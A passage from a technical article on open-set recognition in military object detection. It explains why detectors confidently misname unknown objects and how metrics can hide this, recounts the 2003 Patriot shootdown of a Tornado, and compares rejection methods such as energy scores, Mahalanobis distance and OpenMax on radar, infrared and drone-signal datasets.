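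OSAD's average precision was 6.5 to 12.0 percent for aircraft types that appeared in the training images without labels, and 9.2 to 18.4 percent for types that were absent from those images. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training had taught the detector to treat the unlabelled aircraft as background. If so, leaving the unknown aircraft out of the training images would have been better than including them without labels.

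The other four open-set detectors in the study also did better on the absent types. OSAD's results were similar on a second dataset, made up largely of airliners, where it scored at most 2.0 percent on unlabelled types and 5.2 to 7.9 percent on absent ones. But the two kinds of test used different images, and easier images would have helped every detector, so the results are consistent with suppression but don't prove it. A cleaner experiment would train two detectors on the same known aircraft, one with the unlabelled types in its training images and one without, and test both on the same images.

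### Why a perfect score can hide the loss

Developers are slower to notice the suppression because it doesn't lower their test scores. Most tests combine recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, and both are measured against the labels.

A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the labelled box enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. Average precision is the precision for one class averaged over the whole range of recall. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, averages this score across the known classes.

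A test image might contain 12 labelled trucks and three unlabelled objects, such as a launcher, a radar mast and a tracked robot. The detector finds all 12 trucks and reports nothing else. Its precision and recall are both 12/12, so its average precision for trucks is 100 percent. The mAP is also 100 percent, because trucks are the only labelled class in the image. However, the detector found only 80 percent of the 15 objects.

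Suppose a second detector finds the same trucks but also draws boxes around the other three objects and labels them "truck". Its precision is 12/15, or 80 percent. Its average precision could also fall as low as 80 percent if those three boxes have higher confidence scores than the trucks. The second detector scores lower even though it has shown the analyst where the three other objects are. Jaiswal and colleagues likewise criticise mAP for penalising detectors that find objects of unknown types. A team that picks the version of its detector with the highest mAP may therefore be picking the one that ignores the most unlabelled objects.

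Developers do want a truck detector to ignore haystacks, but mAP treats a haystack and a rocket launcher alike, because neither has a label.

Testing on held-out classes reveals some of the loss, because the testers have labels that they kept out of training, but it covers only the kinds of object that somebody chose to label. Kim and colleagues labelled every object in their test images from RoboNet, a collection of images of robot arms handling objects in bins. On those images, OLN's average precision was 13 to 16 points higher than the standard approach's.

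A bin holds a limited number of things, but a drone frame of a town might contain hundreds, and the testers would have to agree on which count as objects. Xiao and colleagues faced this question when OSAD marked an oil drum as unknown. They had wanted OSAD to find unknown aircraft, but conceded that the drum was an unknown object too.

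## How a classifier gives an unknown object a known name

Even after training, a classifier still draws boxes around some unknown objects and gives them the name of a listed class they resemble. The wrong name often comes with a high confidence score because of what the score compares and how the classifier divides possible inputs among its classes.

### What a confidence score compares

For each region, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, which can be positive or negative. A higher raw score means that the region's features fit the class better. The software then converts the raw scores to confidence scores. Many detectors do this with softmax, which Han and colleagues write as:

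p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_c is the raw score for class c, and the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose a classifier has the classes tank, truck and gun, and a picture of a tank gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32. Dividing each by the total gives confidence scores of 0.936 for tank, 0.047 for truck and 0.017 for gun.

A picture of the tracked supply robot gets raw scores of 3, 0 and −1. Each is one point lower than the tank's, so the robot fits every class less well. The exponentials are 20.09, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 21.45, and the confidence score for "tank" is again 0.936. Subtracting 1 from every raw score divides each exponential and their total by about 2.72, so the confidence score stays the same. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 would also give 0.936.

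Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores. A confidence of 0.94 for "tank" means that the raw score for tank is much higher than those for truck and gun. It doesn't measure whether the object belongs to any of the listed classes.

A background class adds a fourth raw score to the sum. If the network gives the robot a raw score of 2 for background, the confidence score for "tank" falls to 0.70. If it gives −1, the score stays at 0.92. The background class helps only if the network gives the robot a high raw score for background, and it may not, since the robot never appeared in the training images.

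Other detectors score each class separately with a sigmoid function:

p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_c))

The tank's raw score of 4 now gives 0.98, and the robot's 3 gives 0.95. The robot's poorer fit lowers its score, but both objects easily pass a threshold of 0.5. The robot would fall below that threshold only if its raw score for "tank" were negative, and nothing in the network's training has taught it to give the robot a negative score.

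### Regions without training examples

A much simpler classifier shows why raw scores can be high for unfamiliar objects. Suppose it separates cars from trucks by length alone, using training examples of cars 4 to 5 metres long and trucks 7 to 8 metres long. Training puts the boundary at 6 metres, halfway between the longest car and the shortest truck. If the raw score for "truck" gains 2 points on the score for "car" with every metre beyond the boundary, a 7.5-metre truck is labelled a truck with a softmax confidence of 0.95. The confidence keeps rising with length, even as objects become less like any truck in the training data, so a 12-metre bus is labelled a truck with a confidence above 0.99999, and a 60-metre barge with an even higher one.

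In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues described this problem for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Training places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This works well between the classes, but everything on one side of the boundary gets the same label, however far away it is. In their illustration, a classifier has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the boundary, so the classifier labels it a dog.

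Scheirer and colleagues use the term open space for the region far from known data, where a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label. They define open space risk as:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball that contains both O, the open space that gets the label, and all the examples of the class. The risk is the share of the labelled region that lies far from any example.

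For the truck classifier, suppose that "far" means more than a metre from the nearest training truck and that lengths run up to 100 metres. The classifier labels everything from 6 to 100 metres as a truck, a span of 94 metres. The 91 metres above 9 are open space, so the risk is 91/94, or 0.97. If lengths run up to 1,000 metres, the risk is 0.997. Adding an upper limit of 10 metres to the class would cut the risk to 0.25, however far the range of lengths extended.

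The limit has a price, because the classifier would now reject a real truck 11 metres long. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising two quantities together:

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

R_E is the error on the training data, and λ sets its weight. Ordinary training minimizes only R_E, so a label can cover a wide-open region without increasing the error, as long as no training example there has a different label.

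The numbers in such a calculation depend on what counts as far, and Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possible definition. Their argument also applies less directly to a neural network. The last layer of a typical detector separates classes with flat boundaries, but it draws them in a space of features that the network has calculated from the image. An unknown object won't necessarily be far from the known ones in that space, so limiting the label "tank" to the region near known tanks would not catch every unknown object.

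### Four ways to reject a region

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues first formalised the open-set problem for object detectors in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020). They sorted detectors into four designs by how the classifier handles regions that contain nothing of interest. A US Naval Research Laboratory contract paid for part of the work, although the images were everyday photographs.

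| Design | Examples | How the detector can reject a region | Weakness with unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several classes, no background | OverFeat | It has no separate answer for "none of these" | The design assumes that every region matches a known class, and developers have abandoned it |
| Several classes plus background | Fast R-CNN, Faster R-CNN, SSD | Background takes a share of the probability | Training images cover only some of the objects to reject |
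| One-versus-rest | R-CNN, RetinaNet | Every class gets a low score of its own | Objects far from the training data can still score high |
| Objectness-based | The YOLO family | A separate score for whether the region holds a known object is low | The score is also high for many unknown objects |

One-versus-rest classifiers have the advantage of scoring each class separately, so if a region shows a person sitting on a chair with a cat on their lap, all three scores can be close to 1. But "the rest" includes only the negatives in the training data. The classifier learns a boundary between tanks and those negatives, and it also applies the label "tank" to any empty space beyond the tanks. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that such classifiers generally have unbounded open space risk.

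A background class doesn't limit the risk to a known level either. In the length example, adding sheds 15 to 20 metres long as background would probably stop the classifier from labelling a barge as a truck. It would still label a square tent 7.5 metres across as a truck, because it learned nothing about width from the sheds. A detector uses hundreds or thousands of features, and developers would need background examples for every way an unknown object might differ from the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues add that no dataset can sample every kind of object a detector might meet.

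The background score also has less influence than one would expect from the design. Dhamija and colleagues found that even objects of known classes get a higher probability for background than for the correct class. The software therefore checks each known class against the threshold separately instead of picking the highest score overall. A region with 0.60 for background and 0.30 for tank still produces a box marked "tank" if the threshold is 0.05, which Han and colleagues used for their standard Faster R-CNN.

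Dhamija and colleagues gave a photograph of an elephant to detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, which include cows and horses but no elephants. Faster R-CNN output "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with a score of 0.93. Softmax scores for one region can't add up to more than 1, so these labels must come from two different regions. RetinaNet output "cow" with a score of 0.77.

*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which Faster R-CNN labelled unfamiliar sheep as cows and horses with confidence scores of 90 to 98 percent. Researchers chose both pictures to illustrate the problem, so the pictures show that this error can occur with high confidence, but not how often it does.

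### Counting the wrong names

One of the two main measures researchers use for this error is absolute open-set error, the number of times a detector gives an unknown object the name of a known class. The 18,331 errors in the indoor scenes described earlier are such a count.

Wilderness Impact, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, measures how much unknown objects reduce precision on the known classes:

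WI = (P_K / P_K∪U − 1) × 100

P_K is the detector's precision counting only known objects and ordinary false alarms, and P_K∪U is its precision counting unknown objects as well. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes marked "truck" and 80 of them are correct, so P_K is 0.80. The testers then add images of unknown objects, and the detector marks 25 of those objects as trucks. Precision falls to 80/125, or 0.64. The Wilderness Impact is 25, meaning that the detector draws 25 extra boxes on unknown objects for every 100 it drew before. Researchers usually calculate this figure at the threshold where the detector finds 80 percent of the known objects.

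Han and colleagues measured both for a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC. They started with 5,000 test images from the same collection and added growing numbers of COCO images that contained none of the 20 known classes.

| COCO images added | Wilderness Impact | Absolute open-set error | mAP on known classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.1 |
| 2,500 | 9.3 | 6,015 | 78.0 |
| 5,000 | 16.1 | 12,409 | 74.5 |
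| 20,000 | 32.9 | 48,618 | 63.9 |

The detector and the known objects are the same in every row, so the mAP falls by 16 points only because the detector gives known names to things in the added images. Both measures therefore depend on the images as well as the detector. The same detector could have very different values on a desert road and in a crowded market, and a unit that sees only the test score from the developers' own images would not know which values to expect.

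The two measures can also disagree. On another set of images, with 20 unknown classes, Han and colleagues found a Wilderness Impact of 18.4 for Faster R-CNN and 14.6 for RetinaNet, so RetinaNet did better on that measure. But its absolute open-set error was 38,071, compared with 15,118 for Faster R-CNN. The absolute count includes every box above the detector's threshold, so a detector that produces many low-scoring boxes does badly on it.

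Raising Faster R-CNN's confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 cut its absolute open-set error by 21 percent, to 11,941. Its Wilderness Impact rose slightly, to 18.8. The higher threshold removed many low-confidence labels but did not make the confident ones more reliable.

Han and colleagues report that in Dhamija and colleagues' comparison, detectors with a background class handled unknown objects better than one-versus-rest and objectness-based designs. A background class is worth having, even though it sets no upper limit on the risk.

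### Results from newer detectors

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested Faster R-CNN and two newer designs, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. They divided the absolute open-set error by the number of labelled unknown objects to get a share that can be compared across datasets. Each detector used the threshold that gave the best mAP on its known classes.

The "near" and "far" columns below are for detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. Near objects resemble a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, and far objects don't. The "farther" column is for detectors trained on road scenes and tested on photographs that look even less like their training images. Montoya and colleagues ran each detector with several rejection methods. These figures come from runs in which the method correctly rejected at most 3 percent of the unknown objects, so they should be close to the detector's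 results without a rejection method.

| Detector | Near objects given a known name (%) | Far objects (%) | Farther objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 44.6 | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 43.6 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| RT-DETR | 23.8 | 7.5 | 28.6 |

YOLOv8 was no better than the much older Faster R-CNN. RT-DETR gave fewer wrong names to near and far objects, but its advantage on near objects almost disappeared on a second collection of photographs, where it misnamed 31.7 percent of them and Faster R-CNN misnamed 35.0 percent. When trained on road scenes, RT-DETR misnamed more than a quarter of the farther objects, while the other two misnamed about one in twenty. Montoya and colleagues report that wrong names generally become rarer as objects get less familiar. That holds for their averages, but relying on it for RT-DETR would be a serious mistake.

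Confident wrong names like the elephant's are common, but in every cell of the table the detector missed more unknown objects than it misnamed. RT-DETR drew no box around about 76 percent of the near objects and 92 percent of the far ones.

*Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the confidence scores of Deformable DETR, a detector trained on all 80 COCO classes. Most unknown objects scored more like background, such as grass, than like known objects, such as cars. On a scale where 0 means identical score distributions, unknown objects were 0.13 from background and 0.41 from known objects.

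Zhang and colleagues also compared detectors built to find unknown objects. An existing test set of about 900 photographs had labels for only 433 unknown objects, so they first had the images labelled more thoroughly, which raised the number to 1,853. The absolute open-set error of one detector, CAT, then rose from 1,343 to 4,131, although the detector and nearly all the photographs were the same. The sparser labels had left two-thirds of these errors uncounted. CAT's new count is more than twice the number of unknown objects, so the measure must count several wrong labels on the same object.

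On the improved test, CAT had the highest mAP on known classes of the detectors, but also the highest absolute open-set error, and its Wilderness Impact was 7.3. Zhang and colleagues' own method had almost the same mAP, with an absolute open-set error of 308 and a Wilderness Impact of 4.9. Its training data included a few hundred images with labelled unknown objects, which the developers of a military detector may not have.

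Newer designs still make this error in these tests. But all the tests use civilian photographs, mostly taken from the ground, so the percentages can't be applied to drone video of military vehicles.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

A fielded weapon can misclassify an object without using machine learning. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

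Patriot classified radar tracks using criteria that people had programmed, not classes learned from labelled images. Its computer compared each track's flight profile and other characteristics with these criteria. One characteristic was the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

A track can fail to meet such criteria, so they test membership, which softmax does not. But the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry found them "very broad". The Tornado's flight profile met them when it started its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In Scheirer and colleagues' terms, the label covered a large open space, which included the path of an aircraft coming in to land.

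The broad criteria were one of eight contributory factors. The inquiry set out the other seven separately:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the crew didn't know about. A reply in its encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.
- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
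- The battery was operating on its own, with much of its communications equipment still on the way from the United States. A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew to identify the jet as friendly.
- Patriot crews trained to react quickly and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats more than Iraqi ones or false alarms. This crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.
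- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft with the wrong classification.
- The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without a working IFF were misleading.

Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, called the misidentification the immediate cause but said that "no single cause was to blame". The inquiry's summary doesn't rank the eight factors. It states that a working IFF would have prevented the shooting, but doesn't say the same of tighter criteria. The case is good evidence that an overly broad class can cause a real weapon to misidentify an object, but much weaker evidence that the class definition alone would have caused any deaths.

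The case is also a better example of a class that covers more than its real members than of an unknown object, since an air-defence system deals with aircraft all the time. Tighter criteria would have narrowed the class, but they might also have excluded a missile that Iraq had acquired without the coalition's knowledge, leaving the battery's crew with less warning of a real attack on their radar.

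## Methods that let a classifier answer "unknown"

Softmax cannot answer "none of these", so developers who want that answer have to add a test. Nearly all such tests have the same form. The software calculates a score, S(x), for how well an image x fits the known classes and compares it with a threshold, t:

If S(x) ≥ t, report the best-fitting known class. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

The test can wrongly reject a known object or wrongly accept an unknown one. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better score, so most research has focused on improving the score.

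### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max_c p_c

A confidence threshold can reject an unknown object that fits several classes about equally badly, because none of them gets a high probability. But the tank and the tracked robot in the earlier example got the same confidence, so any threshold that accepts the tank also accepts the robot.

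A score called energy can separate them. It uses the same raw scores, s_c, but keeps the total that softmax divides by:

E(x) = −ln Σ_c exp(s_c)

Lower energy means a better fit. In the earlier example, the totals were 58.32 for the tank and 21.45 for the robot, which give energies of −4.07 and −3.07. With a threshold of −3.5, the classifier accepts the tank and rejects the robot. The third set of raw scores, −6, −9 and −10, has an energy of 5.93, far above the threshold. Some developers use the largest raw score instead, which separates the three in much the same way.

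The energy test relies on raw scores being lower for unfamiliar objects. Standard training does little to ensure this, because adding the same amount to all of an image's raw scores doesn't change the training loss. For example, if the classifier that sorted vehicles by length has a raw score for "truck" that keeps rising with length, a 60-metre barge has lower energy than any real truck, and the test accepts it.

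### Distance from the training examples

Distance scores limit each class to the region around its training examples. The software takes the features z that the network has calculated from the image and measures how far they are from each class's average, μ_c. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

D_c(x) = √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. If training trucks average 7.5 metres long with a standard deviation of 0.3, a 12-metre bus is 15 standard deviations away and the barge is 175. With two features, the formula also accounts for longer trucks tending to be wider, so a long, narrow vehicle is further away than it would be on length or width alone. The software rejects an image if even the nearest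 class is too far away.

The formula treats each class as one oval cloud of examples, which may be inaccurate. Tanks seen from the front and tanks seen from the side could form two separate clouds, with the class average in the empty space between them. The formula would then rate an unknown object in that space as a typical tank.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption. It is the distance from z to the closest training example. Using a more distant neighbour, such as the tenth closest, prevents one mislabelled example from making the test accept an unknown object. The unknown object between the two clouds is far from every individual tank, so this test rejects it. However, the software has to store features for the training examples and search them for every new image, which is harder on a drone than in a data centre.

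Both distances depend on the quality of the features. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Meets Unknown* that distance can't reliably separate an unknown object from a known class if the object's features fall among those of that class.

### Reconstruction error

A different kind of network, an autoencoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it on known classes only, so it should rebuild tanks well and unfamiliar objects badly. The score is the total squared difference between the original pixels, x_i, and the rebuilt ones, x̂_i:

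R(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

The software rejects images with a large reconstruction error. It sums this error over every pixel, including the ground around the vehicle, so it can wrongly reject a familiar tank on unfamiliar ground. It may also accept a plain, box-shaped unknown object because the shape is easy to rebuild.

### Training with real or generated unknowns

Developers can also show the classifier examples of what it should reject. One way is to add a class for them, like the "other" classes described earlier. Another is to keep the label set as it is and add a term to the training loss:

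L = L_known + λ L_unknown, where L_unknown = −(1/K) Σ_c ln p_c

K is the number of known classes, and λ sets the weight of the new term. L_unknown is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and with three classes this minimum is 1.10. If the classifier gives an example of an unknown object the same probabilities as the robot (0.936, 0.047 and 0.017), L_unknown is 2.40, so training pushes those probabilities closer together. The maximum softmax probability then becomes a more useful score, at least for objects similar to the examples.

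Such examples are hard to collect, so some researchers generate them. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Generated examples are easy to produce, but the GAN learns only from the known classes. A GAN trained on tanks and trucks can produce odd mixtures of the two, but it has no information about what a radar mast looks like.

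### OpenMax, step by step

OpenMax replaces softmax as the last step of a classifier that developers have already trained. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They observed that an image's raw scores form a pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark should score highly for "hammerhead", but also fairly highly for other sharks and very low for "baseball". An unknown object may match a class's own high score without matching the rest of the pattern. OpenMax measures that mismatch as follows:

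1. Developers run the training images through the network and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each class, they average the raw scores of those images, which gives the class's mean activation vector.
2. They measure how far each of these images is from its class's mean, take the largest distances and fit a Weibull distribution to them. Statisticians often use this curve to model extreme values. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve gives the probability that an image at distance d is too far out to belong to class c:
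 F_c(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ_c)/λ_c]^κ_c)
 The fit sets the three constants. If they were τ = 10, λ = 4 and κ = 2, a distance of 12 would give 0.22 and a distance of 18 would give 0.98.
3. For a new image, the software calculates the raw scores, s_c, and the distance from each class's mean, d_c.
4. It lowers the scores of the α highest-ranked classes according to their distances:
 s′_c = s_c × [1 − r_c F_c(d_c)]
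 The factor r_c is 1 for the top class and falls in equal steps for lower-ranked classes.
5. It adds up everything it has taken away, Σ_c (s_c − s′_c), and makes the total the raw score of a new class, "unknown".
6. It applies softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022) published the intermediate figures for two radar images in *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*. Their network had eight known classes, including the BTR70 armoured vehicle and the American M2.

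| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Class with the highest raw score | BTR70, at 22.38 | M2, at 20.95 |
| Distance from that class's mean | 5.53 | 20.26 |
| Weibull probability of being too far out | 0 | Above 0.99 |
| That class's score after step 4 | 22.38 | 0.01 |
| Score for "unknown" | 14.24 | 39.94 |
| Answer | BTR70 | Unknown |

Softmax alone would have labelled the second image an M2 with a confidence of 0.99. (The formula printed in Bendale and Boult's paper for step 4 would leave a distant class's score untouched, which contradicts their own description. Giusti and colleagues' figures follow the version above.)

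Step 4 also has the flaw of raising negative raw scores. In the first image, it raised the M60 tank's score from −17.27 to −15.11, which took about 2 points off "unknown". Giusti and colleagues warn that a network with many negative raw scores can push "unknown" so low that OpenMax never rejects anything, while one with no negative scores can make it reject known vehicles. Adjusting α can correct for this, but they argue that choosing it well requires knowledge of the unknown objects. Their own version uses neither α nor the Weibull fit. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023) also tried to remove the need for prior knowledge in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*.

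Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images with a network trained on 1,000 everyday classes. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, an improvement of 4.3 percentage points. Half of the 30,000 images it should have rejected were "fooling" images, artificial patterns designed to get a confident wrong label. OpenMax was very good at rejecting those, so its advantage on real unknown objects may be smaller.

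### Radar images

Researchers often test open-set recognition on MSTAR with the BMP2, BTR70 and T72 as known classes and the other seven of its ten usual vehicle types as unknown. This test has an openness of 0.32 by the formula given earlier. OpenMax did only slightly better on it than softmax with a threshold, with an F1 score averaged over the classes of 67.5 percent against 64.2 percent.

RCS-OSR (short for "reinforced class separability" and "open set recognition"), a method from 2024, did much better by changing how the network learns its features. During training, the loss pulls each image's features toward a typical point for its class and pushes the typical points of different classes apart. The aim is to leave room between the classes for unknown vehicles. The software rejects an image if its features are further from the nearest typical point than those of any correctly classified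 training image of that class.

| Method | Approach | Known vehicles named correctly (%) | Unknown vehicles rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL | Generated unknowns | 68.2 | 73.3 |
| OpenMax | Weibull fit to distances | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| CAC | Fixed centre for each class | 81.1 | 96.3 |
| CGDL | Autoencoder | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| RCS-OSR | Compact, well-separated classes | 94.4 | 94.2 |

These are the best published signs that a classifier can reject unfamiliar military vehicles. But RCS-OSR misidentifies or rejects about one known vehicle in 18, while an ordinary network that can't answer "unknown" misidentifies about one in 100 on MSTAR's standard test.

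The result also depends heavily on which vehicles are known. RCS-OSR's overall accuracy was 94.2 percent with the usual three known types, but 81.6 percent in another test with four known types chosen at random and six unknown. That test had more known classes and fewer unknown ones, so one would expect it to be easier.

The surrounding ground is another reason for caution, because Shaya found that it was enough to identify most MSTAR vehicles. An unknown vehicle also has its own surrounding ground, so a method might reject it partly because that ground is unfamiliar. RCS-OSR includes a component designed to focus on the vehicle, but a test with the vehicles blanked out would show more directly how much the ground contributes.

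Some newer work uses radar range profiles, which show how strongly each part of a target reflects along the radar's line of sight. *A Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition Method for Radar Target HRRP* (2026) deals with known classes that have only five or ten training examples each. The method draws a sphere around each class in feature space and treats everything outside the spheres as unknown. It was more accurate than existing methods by 6.2 percentage points with five examples and 2.9 with ten. It also ran on a small embedded chip in about 2 milliseconds per target, using 2.25 watts, so limited computing power needn't prevent a classifier on board an aircraft from rejecting unknown targets.

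### Infrared and visible images

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on ordinary and infrared images of eight ground vehicles from DSIAC, a public military dataset. The vehicles were a pickup, a sport vehicle, a BTR70, a BRDM2, a BMP2, a T72, a ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun and a 2S3 howitzer. In each run, five randomly chosen vehicles were known and the other three were unknown. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the test, and two of its researchers took part. Safaei and colleagues call this the first work on the open-set problem in automatic target recognition, although other researchers had published on the problem for radar images by 2016.

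One method adds a yes/no classifier for each known class. The main classifier first picks the most likely class, such as "T72". The yes/no classifier for the T72 then scores whether the vehicle is one, and the software labels the vehicle "unknown" if the score is below 0.9. During training, each image updates only the yes/no classifiers for its true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Otherwise, the many negative examples would bias every yes/no classifier toward "no".

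Safaei and colleagues report two measures. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when "unknown" is treated as a sixth class. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known vehicle gets a better score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is perfect separation. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The figures below combine images taken from 1, 2 and 3 kilometres away.

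| Method | AUROC, visible (%) | AUROC, infrared (%) | Accuracy, visible (%) | Accuracy, infrared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score | 91.7 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 72.1 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.7 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| OpenMax | 93.9 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| Yes/no classifier for each class | 94.9 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 86.4 |

The new method's accuracy is 5 to 8 points higher than softmax's, but its AUROC is less than 1 point higher, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. So it seems to separate known from unknown vehicles about as well as softmax does. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from a better threshold or from identifying the known vehicles more reliably.

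The new method's AUROC on infrared images fell with distance, from 96.3 percent at 1 kilometre to 87.5 percent at 3 kilometres, where results also varied much more between runs. The dataset includes images taken from up to 5 kilometres away.

Safaei and colleagues cropped each vehicle out of the image using the dataset's own boxes, so their classifier never had to find a vehicle. MSTAR's images are also already centred on the vehicle. The OSAD detector also had to find the aircraft in large radar scenes, and it scored far lower on unknown aircraft. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a good result on cropped images is weak evidence of how well a complete detector would work.

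A military dataset can include "unknown" as an ordinary class, which doesn't involve open-set recognition. *FDCT* (2025) describes a collection of 461 pairs of infrared images in which "UNKNOWN" is one of seven classes, alongside vehicles such as the M60A3 tank. A classifier trained on it learns what those particular "unknown" vehicles look like, but doesn't learn a general way to reject other unfamiliar vehicles.

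### Drone radio signals

Many drones exchange radio signals with a controller on the ground, and the signals differ between models. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to use these signals to recognise unknown models. They used public recordings of 24 civilian drones and controllers, plus a class for background radio noise. They treated 20 of the 25 classes as known. The five unknown classes included the DJI Phantom 3 drone and the Futaba T14SG controller.

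Gao and colleagues turn 3 milliseconds of signal into an image of its frequencies over time and train a network on the known classes. A GAN then generates imitations of the known signals. The researchers assign the label "unknown" to the imitations that the network misclassifies and use them to retrain only the network's last layer. Finally, they apply OpenMax.

The system correctly identified 95.1 percent of the known signals and 96.1 percent of the unknown ones. It recognised 2.2 percentage points fewer of the unknown signals with OpenMax alone, and 3.0 points fewer with the original generative OpenMax, which retrains the whole network. Using generated examples can therefore work slightly worse than using none. Gao and colleagues explain that retraining the whole network changed the features and made the generated examples easy to tell apart from real signals, including the unknown ones.

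These results depend on a step in which Gao and colleagues removed stretches of recording that were too weak to contain a drone's signal. Without it, the system recognised only 65.0 percent of the unknown signals, though its accuracy on the known ones barely changed. One likely reason is that some samples from unknown drones contained only noise, and "background" was a known class.

The recordings also came from close range. Some were made indoors, 5 metres from the receiver, and the rest at the nearest of three outdoor distances. Gao and colleagues left out the longer distances because many of those signals were very weak or missing. A unit trying to identify drones before they arrive would work mostly with such longer-range signals.

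### Setting the threshold without unknown examples

Developers usually have plenty of known examples and no unknown ones, so they set the threshold from the known examples. They might take 1,000 images of known classes held out of training, sort them by energy and put the threshold just above the 950th lowest. The test will then accept about 95 percent of known objects, as long as the images in the field resemble those 1,000. If the tanks in the field are covered in snow, for example, the test could reject many more of them as unknown.

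This procedure doesn't determine how many unknown objects the classifier accepts. With the same threshold, it might reject nearly every barge and accept nearly every tracked robot, and the developers couldn't tell this from their 1,000 images.

Zhao and colleagues describe a popular rule that sets the threshold at the lowest confidence score of any known example. This accepts all the known examples, but one blurred photograph of a tank can lower the threshold for every class. RCS-OSR uses a similar rule with distances but sets a separate limit for each class, so an odd example of a tank doesn't loosen the limit for trucks.

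Calibration, which adjusts confidence scores so that labels with a score of 0.9 are correct 90 percent of the time, doesn't solve the problem either. *MetaMax* (2022) points out that conventional calibration assumes every input belongs to a known class.

Developers can also choose a threshold using stand-ins for unknown objects. For example, they might train a temporary classifier without the class "gun", treat guns as unknown and choose the threshold that best separates them from tanks and trucks. Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax with a sample of images from outside the label set, but only to set its general sensitivity. They say that nobody can optimise a threshold experimentally for all the unknown objects that might appear. In their tests, fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances led OpenMax to reject more unknown images, but also more known ones.

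Some published results rely on more information than a military developer would have. Zhao and colleagues used a fifth of their unknown examples to tune their system and tested it on the rest, which came from the same classes. Across their three datasets, none of which contained military images, the best threshold ranged from 4.5 to 13.0, so a threshold that works for one set of images may be badly wrong for another. Gao and colleagues chose how many distances to use in the Weibull fit by balancing accuracy on known and unknown signals, which also requires examples to represent the unknown.

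*Threshold-free Adaptive Open-set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition* avoids a preset threshold by training "unknown" as one more class on GAN-generated radar images. The boundary between known and unknown then depends on how different the generated images are from the real ones, which the developers still have to choose without seeing an unknown vehicle.

### What the operator sees after a rejection

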